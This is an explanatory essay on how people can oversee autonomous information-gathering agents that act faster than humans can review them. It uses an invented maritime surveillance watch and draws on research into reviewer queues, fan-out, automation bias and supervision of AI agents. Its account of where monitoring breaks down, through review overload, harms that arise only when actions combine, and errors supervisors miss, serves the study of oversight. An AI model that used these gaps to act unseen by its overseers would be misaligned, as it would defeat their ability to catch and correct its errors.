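# Human oversight of autonomous information-gathering agents that act faster than people can review

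## What does an autonomous information-gathering agent decide?

An autonomous information-gathering agent, or gathering agent, is software that chooses for itself which sources or sensors to consult, and acts on that choice, to pursue a goal people have set. Some gathering agents order satellite images or point telescopes. Others search databases and the open web. A channel is any source that an agent can draw on or act through. Newer agents can work across many channels at once, often within seconds. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and satellite companies are building such software largely because sensors now produce more data than their staff can review.

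Commanders have long delegated decisions about how to gather information. When an admiral asks where a ship has gone, a staff officer usually picks the satellite. An autonomous agent replaces that officer with software that works too fast for anyone to review each choice. Whoever fields such a system has to decide how much it may choose alone and what a person supervising it can usefully do.

Take an invented case, a maritime watch: a small room of officers who follow 1,000 ships in a busy sea. They have five channels.

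- Radar satellites see through cloud and darkness, but show a hull as a bright smudge with no name on it.
- Optical satellites give pictures good enough to recognise a vessel, in daylight and clear weather.
- Radio satellites pick up a ship's own emissions, such as its navigation radar, and estimate where they came from.
- Transponders on the ships broadcast identity, position and course, unless a crew switches them off or enters false data.
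- The open web holds port schedules, ownership registers and whatever sailors post.

The officers want custody of all 1,000 ships, which means knowing where each one is, accurately enough for the mission, without losing it between observations. Their budget buys 40 satellite images a day. If each image caught one ship, they would see any given ship once in 25 days, so somebody or something has to choose which ships to image. They give that choice to a gathering agent, along with a mandate, meaning the goals, priorities, limits and duration that people set in advance. Here the mandate is to keep custody of all the ships for a week, put tankers under sanctions first, stay within the budget, and report any ship that loiters over a seabed cable.

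### The collection cycle

Intelligence staffs describe gathering as a cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How The IC Works* divides it into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Policymakers set the priorities at the start, and a finished report can prompt requests for more, which restarts the cycle. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine note *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) divides the work into tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination, which can run in sequence, at the same time or independently.

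For the maritime watch, one turn of the cycle might begin when a tanker stops transmitting and the officers need to know where it is. Tasking means ordering a sensor or source to collect something specific, in this case a radar image of a stretch of water before midnight. The satellite collects the radar echoes, and processing turns them into an image and picks out the hulls. Exploitation, which the American account calls analysis, means working out which hull is probably the tanker. The officers then receive a report that shows a second vessel alongside, which creates a new need to find out whose it is.

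Most decisions happen at the tasking step. In the UK Ministry of Defence's account, staff check that a request comes from someone entitled to make it and that no earlier collection has already answered it. They rank requests against the commander's priorities and assign sensors in that order until none are left. The remaining requests wait for the next planning round or go to another headquarters. Once a mission is under way, requests can be handled faster through retasking, in which a collection operations manager with the necessary authority weighs a new request against the current plan and can redirect a sensor already in use, usually over secure chat. Standing procedures must state how far that manager's authority extends, when a decision has to go higher and to whom, and staff must record what they decided. An information-gathering agent doing the same job needs the same things written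 down. When the agent passes a decision to a person because a condition that people set beforehand has arisen, this is called escalation.

Retasking often starts with cueing, the use of one sensor's detection to direct another sensor. British doctrine distinguishes cueing from tipping, which broadcasts a detection to all interested units without obliging any of them to respond. A cue is an instruction, usually with a time limit, based on what the doctrine calls a contract, agreed when the mission was planned. In the doctrine's example, a radar platform that tracks moving objects warns a protected site of anything that comes within 5 kilometres, and a second platform with a video camera then investigates. A contract for the maritime watch might be to order a radar image around a ship's last known position when its transponder goes silent.

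Software can already choose which satellite images to buy, order them, and use the results to decide what to order next. In *Closed-Loop Satellite Planning and Scheduling for Low-Latency Data Collection*, Dhingra, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a system that their company, Auria, built to buy commercial satellite images. The only manual step in their demonstration was configuring the mission, which was to monitor a location for a particular ship and to search for the ship if it was missing. The software looks up what several satellite operators can offer, scores the options by cost and by the expected value of the information, and places the order. It then passes the image to a program that detects ships, and compares the result with the ship's usual pattern of behaviour. The expected ship did not appear in the image, so the software ordered a picture of another place associated with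 it. This is the developer's own account of one demonstration, with the ship and place anonymised. It shows that software can carry out these steps without a person, but it is little evidence of how often the software chooses well.

Other developers are working on the same chain. Riverside Research's *Analytic Orchestration*, a short brochure, describes software that receives a detection from a wide-field sensor, compares the opportunities for a closer look, selects one and sends the tasking message to the satellite company. The software's targets include objects in orbit as well as on Earth.

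Some steps in such a loop take much longer than others. In Dhingra and colleagues' system, all the steps except satellite collection took under five seconds in total. When the team modelled seven operators as a single pool, the median wait from request to data was 85 minutes, against 141 for the best operator alone. In practice, the delay was longer than the model suggested. The team queried one real operator every hour for two weeks, and the shortest notice it would accept for an order had a median of 32 to 48 hours, depending on the target. The software therefore chooses in seconds, but the image may arrive two days later, a delay that a web search doesn't have.

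### Schedulers and language-model agents

Auria's system is a scheduler that uses a formula to score a list of possible collections supplied by the satellite operators, then chooses among them. When the ship is missing, the system follows a rule and looks at a place that someone identified beforehand as likely. An engineer can say what kinds of order the software is able to place, but not which one it will place on a given day.

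A language-model agent connects the kind of model behind chatbots to tools such as a search engine, a database or an interface for ordering images. Given a goal in ordinary words, the model writes a query, reads the results and decides what to look up next, instead of choosing from a menu of options. If the officers ask who controls the silent tanker, the agent might go from a ship register to a company filing to a director's social-media page, with each step depending on what the last page contained. This suits open-ended questions but makes the agent's path much harder to predict. A system can also combine the two kinds of agent, with a language model interpreting the request and a scheduler placing the order. The UK Ministry of Defence forecast in 2023 that machines would break intelligence problems into parts, suggest solutions and assign suitable sensors to them.

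### Where people stand

With a human in the loop, a system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts when nobody is in a position to approve or stop it in time. Auria's product lets the customer choose either of the first two. On the maritime watch, an officer who confirms each image order is in the loop, and one who watches the orders scroll past and can cancel them is on the loop. If the agent buys images all night and the officers read the list in the morning, they are out of the loop.

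These phrases are rough because they treat a system as one thing that a person either controls or doesn't. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave a finer description, still used by engineers and psychologists, that divides what automation can do into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the maritime watch, software might acquire information almost unaided and do most of the analysis, such as matching a hull to a name. The officers might still decide whether to send a patrol aircraft, and the aircrew would carry out that decision. There would then be a human in the loop when an aircraft is sent, but not when the satellites collect information.

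The model's four functions are a good inventory of what an organisation can hand over, but they are less useful for predicting how the officers will behave afterwards. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, Kaber, agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination work.

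A gathering agent also fits the model poorly because it performs all four functions as part of the first, acquiring information. To acquire anything, it must already have analysed what it knows, chosen between channels and acted on that choice. The model lists choosing an action third, as if the agent decided only after gathering information.

### Choosing a source is a decision

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent acquires decision rights when it selects its own sources, because officers can only weigh the information that reaches them. "Decision rights" is a term from command theory for who gets to decide what.

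A small calculation shows where the decision hides. Suppose the silent tanker is in port A with a probability of 70 percent, in port B with 20 percent, and stopped over a seabed cable with 10 percent. The agent can afford one image. A common rule, and Auria's software uses a version of it, is to pick the image that should reduce uncertainty the most. Measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and assume that an image always shows the ship if the ship is there. An image of a place where the ship is with probability *p* then removes, on average,

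H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. That comes to 0.88 for port A, 0.72 for port B and 0.47 for the cable, so the agent orders port A.

The arithmetic is correct, but the officers might still have wanted an image of the cable, because they would need to act tonight only if the tanker was there. If the image of port A shows no tanker, the chance that it is over the cable rises from 10 to 33 percent, but by then the satellite has passed. Nobody overruled the officers, who simply received a report about port A. They could have prevented this by giving the cable more weight in the agent's mandate, but how much more is a judgement about what matters. Leaving the weight out is also a judgement, because the formula then treats every place as equally important.

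It makes some sense to let the agent gather information freely and require a person's approval only for actions, such as sending the patrol aircraft. An officer can throw away a useless photograph, and a watch that had to approve every observation could not keep up with the ships. But this approach assumes that gathering does no harm until someone acts on the result, and that assumption fails in at least three kinds of case.

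Privacy is the most familiar concern. Sensors take in more than anyone asked for, and the UK Ministry of Defence reports that on most platforms this incidental collection exceeds what the mission called for. It advises treating all of it as equally valuable when it is collected, since its use may only emerge later. An agent that searches the web for the tanker's crew will likewise gather their relatives' photographs. The U.S. Intelligence Community places a safeguard at this stage by requiring all collection methods to be lawful and subject to oversight, which it describes as a balance between essential information and individuals' privacy. A stored file can leak, or turn up years later in answer to a different question. Still, the argument that a file nobody opens hurts nobody has some force, and legal definitions differ on when a record counts as collected.

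The harm from diverting a sensor is harder to explain away, because it doesn't depend on any later act. There is rarely enough capacity to meet every request, as the British doctrine note stresses, so photographing one ship usually means not photographing another. When the agent takes its fortieth image of port A, a ship elsewhere may go untracked, and no later image can show where it was that evening. This argument applies only to scarce channels, since reading a database record does not use it up.

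Some ways of looking also reveal the collector's interest to the party under observation. A ship's crew can see an aircraft circling them, and a company may find repeated visits to its website in its logs. Ordering a commercial image reveals the customer's interest to the satellite operator. The UK Ministry of Defence lists escalation of a conflict and counter-detection among the risks of collection, and has the commander set how much risk collectors may run. It also describes operations that gather information by acting against the enemy, in which forces present a target to provoke a reaction that sensors can observe.

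The view that gathering information is harmless is most nearly true for a channel such as the transponders. Receiving a public broadcast doesn't divert a satellite from another ship or alert a crew, and it reveals little that the ship wasn't already announcing. But the agent still decides which of the 1,000 tracks to check against other channels, and the officers may never hear about the false tracks it doesn't check.

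## Why can people not review every action?

The officers could learn what the agent left unchecked if someone reviewed each of its decisions before it took effect. On the maritime watch, this review would take far more people than the room holds. Suppose each of the 1,000 ships prompts a retasking every 30 minutes. Few of these retaskings can be image orders, since the budget still buys only 40 a day. Most change which cheaper sources the agent consults, such as when it compares a transponder track with a port schedule or looks up a ship's owner.

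That makes 2,000 decisions an hour. If a reviewer needs two minutes to see what the agent knew and what else it could have done, one person can review 30 an hour. Reviewing every decision would take 67 reviewers working without a pause, or 84 if each is busy 80 percent of the time. Keeping 84 reviewers on duty day and night would take about 350 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

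One officer could check the day's 40 image orders in 80 minutes, at two minutes each. But an officer who approves an image of port A sees only the last step. The agent's reasons for preferring port A came from many small choices about which tracks and records to look at, and an officer who never reviews those choices has to trust the reasons without checking them.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, gives the limit in general form. Proper review is possible only if

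V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs for each one at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available. On the watch, V × L comes to 4,000 minutes of review for every hour of operation. Ten reviewers supply 600 minutes, or 15 percent of that. They can review 15 percent of the decisions properly and ignore the rest, or they can give each decision 18 seconds. Either way, they will catch fewer errors.

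### Queues

A team with enough reviewers for the average hour will still fall behind at busy times, because decisions don't arrive evenly. Five ships may go silent in one minute and none in the next ten. Decisions pile up while reviewers are busy, and reviewers can't save idle minutes for later.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer and random arrivals. The mean time from a decision's arrival to its clearance, including the review itself, is

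1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 30 decisions an hour and 24 arrivals, that is one sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer's load | Mean time to clearance | Decisions taking over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 85% |

Increasing arrivals from 24 to 29 adds about a fifth to the work and multiplies the delay by six. At 30 or more arrivals, the queue grows without limit.

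The model assumes that decisions arrive independently, at a steady average rate. Review times vary around the two-minute mean, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The reviewer takes decisions in order of arrival and never tires, and the figures describe a queue that has been running for a long time. Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean time to clearance at 27 arrivals an hour would fall from 20 minutes to 11. The assumption of independent arrivals is too optimistic, since a storm or a bout of jamming can silence 50 transponders at once. One reviewer would need 100 minutes to clear those even if nothing else came in.

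How much a delay matters depends on the intervention window, which is the time between the first sign of a wrong action and the moment it can no longer be prevented or undone. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for building rules into AI agents, similarly treats human oversight of escalated actions as too slow if the expected wait for an operator is longer than the time in which the action can be undone. For information-gathering agents, the effect of a delay depends on the channel. Dhingra and colleagues found that a commercial satellite operator wanted a day or two's notice of an order, so a 20-minute queue does little harm if the customer allows for it. A web search is over in seconds, and the website's log keeps a record of it even if a reviewer later disapproves.

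In the two arrangements that people usually propose, a full queue either makes the agent wait (human in the loop) or lets it act before anyone has looked at the action (human on the loop). *SARC* requires the system to refuse an action when no operator can deal with it in time, which makes sense for a payment. Refusal is less safe for a satellite sensor, because the satellite passes anyway and nobody gets the picture. The officers would have to choose a default for each channel beforehand.

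*SARC* points out that escalation rules and staffing also have to be set together, because the rules determine how many decisions reach the queue. A more cautious rule can make oversight worse by lengthening that queue. If one reviewer receives 29 decisions an hour instead of 24, urgent cases wait longer along with the rest.

### How many machines one person can supervise

People need to look less often if an agent can work safely alone for a while between checks. Robotics researchers have a measure for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once, and estimate it as

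fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of interaction "effort", since nobody can see exactly when an operator is thinking about a robot.)

Suppose the watch divides its ships among several agents. An officer can leave each agent alone for 18 minutes, then needs two minutes to check and redirect it. While one agent runs unattended, the officer has time for nine others, so fan-out (the number of agents one officer can handle) is 18/2 + 1 = 10.

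Real supervisors fall below this upper limit. Each time operators switch robots, they have to work out what the new one is doing, and Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the biggest limit on fan-out. Operators also have to choose which robot to look at. Checking them in turn wastes attention on robots that are doing well. Software can pick the robot that most needs attention, but this depends on a good measure of need. For example, a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement will show waving trees in a gale.

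Neglect time is also hard to measure for an information-gathering agent. When a simple robot meets a rock, it stops, and the operator can see that. Olsen and Goodrich describe a harder case, in which a robot approaches its target quickly but is driving into a dead end, so it seems effective until it has to back out. An agent that has followed the wrong tanker since midnight also seems effective, because its reports keep arriving on time.

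Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for its supervisor. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) In their version, waiting time joins interaction time below the line:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each of the watch's agents waits four minutes for attention, fan-out drops from 10 to 18/6 + 1, or 4.

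They then measured these waits. Twelve people, nine of them serving officers or reserve officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators replanned when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13. The researchers gave each person one of four decision aids. These ranged in automation from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

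The operators took 81.5 seconds on average to work out a problem and send the solution. When they were busy with another drone, the next one waited 35 seconds. The longest waits, averaging 263.7 seconds, came when a drone needed help and the operator hadn't noticed. This loss of awareness made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits into the formula, predicted capacity in the harder session fell by 36 percent for operators who only had to veto, and by up to 67 percent for those with other aids. The queueing model leaves out loss of awareness because it assumes that a free reviewer always knows when a decision is waiting.

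Only three people used each aid, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment didn't measure capacity by adding drones until someone failed. But it found that people lose time mostly by failing to notice problems, which is a serious concern for a watch that hopes to rely on officers glancing at a screen.

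An earlier review, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), compared nine studies of how many vehicles one person could control. The answers ranged from one to 12, and all came from simulations. Operators managed one drone with little help, and two with an autopilot or automatic alerts. They managed four or five when the software did some of the navigation and a person approved its plans. Studies reported between eight and 12 only when the software navigated by itself or acted unless someone vetoed it. The figure of 12 came from a study of missiles that needed people only for high-level decisions such as choosing targets.

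These numbers are rough. Most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether an operator was coping, and the reviewers worked out each system's level of automation afterwards. Apart from one study of air traffic control, every operator supervised vehicles of a single type. None of the studies tested a gathering agent, so a rule of "four or five agents per officer" would have little support. The more useful finding is that capacity rose most when people handed over decisions, so the systems with the highest numbers were also those in which people reviewed the least. In one of the studies, operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually right and attacked more false targets as a result. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

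*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed language-model agent systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the second 29.6 percent. If those shares applied to the maritime watch, it would need 33 reviewers at 80 percent load for the first system and 25 for the second. An organisation therefore can't tell from an agent's accuracy how many people are needed to supervise it.

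### What nobody sees across many channels

Even a watch with enough reviewers would miss some harms, because they result from several actions combined. In one night, the agent might order eight radar passes over the same strait, each for a different ship and each for a good reason, while no satellite looks at the seabed cable. An officer who reviewed any one of those orders would have no grounds to refuse it. Routine lookups can also combine to harm privacy. A crew list gives a sailor's name, a social-media page shows where she lives, and a port schedule gives the days she will be at sea. Together, they show when her house is likely to be empty. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes how an agent can make a series of reasonable decisions that add up to a bad result, leaving investigators no single faulty step to find.

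Using several channels can also make a mistake look like a well-supported fact. Suppose three channels each misidentify a ship one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in 1,000. But if two of them, a port schedule and a ship-tracking website, copy the ship's identity from the third, a transponder broadcast, all three will be wrong together one time in ten. Cueing can add a fourth apparent confirmation if a false broadcast directs a radar satellite to a position where there is a ship, because the radar image doesn't show the ship's name. A reviewer would not catch this mistake by checking whether the sources agree.

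Hiring more reviewers makes it harder to spot combinations of this kind. If 84 people take decisions from a shared queue at random, two related decisions reach the same person about 1 percent of the time. If the watch gave each reviewer 12 ships, that person would notice three sources repeating one broadcast, but not that the ships were competing with someone else's for a satellite. A reviewer assigned to one channel would notice the competition for the satellite but miss the repeated broadcast. Checking every combination would also take too long. An hour's 2,000 decisions make about two million pairs, which would take one person about 555 hours to check at one second a pair.

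Review is harder when several agents share the work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across many agents and handoffs, so that no single log contains all of it. They also argue that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system, because some failures arise only from the way agents interact. The report is a framework built from existing research and conversations with industry, so it is better evidence that these problems can occur than of how often they do.

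Software can catch some combinations. A program could easily count radar passes over one strait and raise an alarm at the fifth, but only if someone had thought to look for that combination.

### More staff or better displays

Hiring more reviewers can fix the queueing part of the problem. When reviewers share one queue, whoever is free takes the next decision, so a large team copes with uneven arrivals much better than one person does. In the simple model, with 2,000 decisions arriving an hour, the average wait for review would be nearly six minutes with 67 reviewers and under a second with 84.

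An organisation that can afford to keep 84 reviewers on duty at all hours can therefore avoid the queue, but employing 350 staff to check an agent makes little sense if the agent is meant to make up for a shortage of analysts. The solution also doesn't last. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that training, tools and hiring increase capacity more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow. The watch can double its agents by starting more copies, but it would then need another 84 trained people on duty.

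Better displays can help too. In the studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, automatic alerts let an operator handle two drones instead of one. If a better screen cut review time on the watch from two minutes to one, 42 reviewers could do the work of 84. But a single reviewer at 80 percent load could do that work only if the screen made each decision clear in 1.44 seconds.

A display can also draw attention to the wrong thing. One of Cummings and Mitchell's aids highlighted times when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. In the harder session, its three users became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed drones that already needed help. Those drones waited longer than the drones of operators with the most automated aid. A feature meant to help can therefore take up more attention than it saves, though three people using one design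 are too little evidence that displays fail in general.

Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for when agents produce more activity than people can examine. Reviewers keep approving actions but scrutinize them less and less, and this can continue for a long time before a harmful action gets through. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, and slowing the system down, pausing its less important agents or adding people when the work exceeds that limit. Slowing an agent down lets people review its actions again, but it sacrifices the speed that made the agent useful. When ships cross a strait in a few hours, the officers might not accept the delay.

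The watch can also have people inspect a sample of decisions, or have software summarise them. A summary raises the same difficulty that Richard and colleagues found in source selection. If software reduces 2,000 decisions to 20 lines, it determines what the officers learn about those decisions.

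## How well do people judge when they supervise fast systems?

A sample or summary of an agent's decisions helps only if the reader can recognise a mistake. For decades, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms. Recent research also covers people who supervise software agents. Supervisors often miss errors they had the means to catch. The rate varies by task, and people who work without automation make many errors too.

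### Taking over after a failure

An officer who has watched an agent work smoothly for six hours may have to take over from it within minutes. That requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on and how it affects the task. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects this awareness by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

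Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. A navigator who chooses a route has to find the current position, compare the alternatives and remember the reasons for the choice, while someone watching a machine choose only has to judge whether its answer is plausible. Long-term loss of skill can also make it harder to take over from the machine, but skills have little time to fade during a laboratory task, so this experiment is mainly evidence about awareness.

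Suppose the maritime watch's agent has followed the wrong tanker since midnight, and an officer discovers this at 4 a.m. Before ordering anything, the officer has to work out which of the night's reports concern the right ship. If the deadline for the next satellite order is 4.10 and the officer hasn't decided by then, the watch misses an image.

One proposed remedy is to automate only part of a job, so that people stay involved in the rest. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a test in which 30 people did a control task at various levels of automation and had to cope when the automation failed. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports that few studies had examined the question systematically and that their results were mixed. A watch therefore can't assume that officers who approve each image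 order will stay aware of everything else the agent is doing.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine didn't flag them (errors of omission).

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. People without the computer did better than those whose computer was very reliable but not perfect.

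A little arithmetic shows how a reliable aid can make people worse. Suppose the aid flags a share *a* of all problems, the person acts on every flag, and the person also catches a share *m* of the problems that the aid misses. Together they catch

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

of the problems. If the aid flags 95 percent and its user, now less watchful, catches one in five of the rest, the total is 96 percent. A careful person with a handful of gauges and no aid might catch 99 percent, and would then be better off without it.

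The maritime watch differs because its officers can't follow 1,000 ships by eye. If they would catch only 60 percent of problems unaided, the same aid is a great improvement, even though it makes them careless about whatever it misses. (This example uses invented numbers and leaves out false alarms.) So an organisation that finds evidence of automation bias also needs to know what its staff would catch on their own before it can justify removing an aid.

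The 4 percent that the officers and the agent both miss may still matter more than its size suggests, because these problems are the ones the agent is bad at noticing rather than a random sample. A smuggler who learns what the agent overlooks can expect the officers to overlook it too.

People who check the evidence can still miss a machine's error. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* identifies "looking-but-not-seeing" as one source of automation bias, in which people look at information that contradicts the machine but don't take it in. A log showing that an officer opened an image therefore doesn't prove that the officer noticed that it showed the wrong hull.

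### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment, with 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Errors in this kind of judgement were fatal in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

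Participants began with five practice rounds, with immediate feedback and no time limit. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

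Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With two possible answers, advice that is right half the time contradicts a person half the time, however skilled the person is. So if hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser agreed with, participants switched to the adviser's answer in almost half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people followed AI advice depended on their background in AI. They measured this background in three ways and estimated how often people at each level would change their answers.

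| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, or using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with no background tended to distrust the AI, those with some background trusted it most, and those with a lot were more selective. Reliance peaked at around the average level of background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The figures for the highest level of background are less certain because few participants came near it. The average combined background score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, and only 25 participants got full marks on the quiz.

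The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. A better test is whether people changed their answers at the right times. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI were correcting an error in around 50 percent of the changes that affected whether an answer was right. For those with more background, it was nearly 70 percent. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow its advice.

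The participants were members of the public, and trained officers would probably stand by their own judgement more often. Horowitz and Kahn see no reason why soldiers should differ on this task, but their own results provide one. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

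Harder images also made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, while describing the AI as well tested added less than two points. If the same holds on the watch, officers would rely most on the agent when the images were poor, which may also be when it is least reliable.

### Supervising software agents

Participants in the aircraft experiment judged one answer at a time, whereas someone who supervises an agent has to judge a long series of actions and decide which to examine.

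*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants worked hard, running tests and inspecting the results, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect (a fault that causes no visible error). They sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

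The study distinguishes how well people think they are supervising, what they do, and whether they catch the errors. Counting the images that officers on a watch open measures only what they do. An officer might enlarge a radar image, measure the hull and confirm that its length matches the tanker's. If two ships in the area have that length, these checks can't establish whether the ship in the image is the tanker, and the officer needs a different kind of sensor.

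*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to supervise agents that operate websites on a person's behalf. The strategies differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved, and 48 participants tried them on the live web. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected those actions once they were visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they didn't improve people's success at intervening as much.

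This is some evidence that a careful mandate helps a watch more than a stop button does. Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. An officer can cancel the fortieth image of port A, but has little reason to do so if the order looks like the previous 39. Participants' ratings favoured different strategies on different measures, with no single best one, and their trust in the agent varied with the context.

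For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents daily. The developers set limits for an agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it work. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. When one developer's agent went wrong, correcting it midway didn't work, and the developer had to stop it and start again.

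Reviewing the finished code was hard because the developers hadn't written it and understood it less well than their own. Whenever an agent fixed one problem, they also had to check the whole result again, in case it had changed something else. They coped by taking shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
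- They skimmed the agent's output and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if the results agreed. An officer who did this could count one false transponder broadcast twice if both agents relied on it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let an agent work freely on prototypes. But the interviews relied on developers' own accounts and can't show how many errors each shortcut let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 used agents regularly.

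### From software to the watch floor

Evidence from other workplaces suggests that these difficulties aren't limited to programmers. A 2026 Social Science Research Council primer, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that for oversight to be effective, people must know enough about a system, see what it does, have control over it and intervene in time. Those conditions are close to the definition of meaningful oversight as oversight by someone with the time, information, skill and authority to change what a system does.

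None of these studies tested officers supervising an information-gathering agent, so their percentages don't apply to a watch floor. Officers would probably show the same habits, though, because when they face a stream of orders they have the same reasons as developers to skim, trust the plan and look most closely at whatever is easiest to check.

In some respects the officer's job is harder than the developer's. A developer who doubts an agent can open the file, run another test or restore yesterday's version, and in the software studies the evidence against the agent usually existed or was easy to produce. An officer may need an image that the agent never collected, and can't go back to photograph a ship where it was last night. The officer's watch also lasts for hours and serious failures are rare, whereas the developers mostly handed over short tasks and expected to find mistakes. Some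 of the ships' crews are also trying to mislead those watching them.

Watch officers also have advantages over developers. They train for the job, work in shifts, hand over to one another, follow standing orders, and can ask a colleague to look at an image. A developer is often alone and in a hurry, and wants the code finished, which is a reason to approve it.

Officers may also know things that the agent doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that, besides fixing errors, people can bring in context and preferences and respond when requirements change. If the admiral changed the priorities at noon and nobody updated the mandate, an officer can see that a sensible-looking order is now wrong, but only if the officer reads it.

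### Whether supervision wears people down

An hour-long experiment can't show how a year of supervising agents affects a person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper published in August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on other people's research to argue that supervising agents makes people worse at the job, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer".

One argument is that agents ask for permission so often that people develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that used to keep people in practice, so their expertise and critical judgement fade and they lose track of what the system is doing. This leaves them poorly prepared to step in when something unusual happens. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do by itself, the less ready its operator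 is to intervene.

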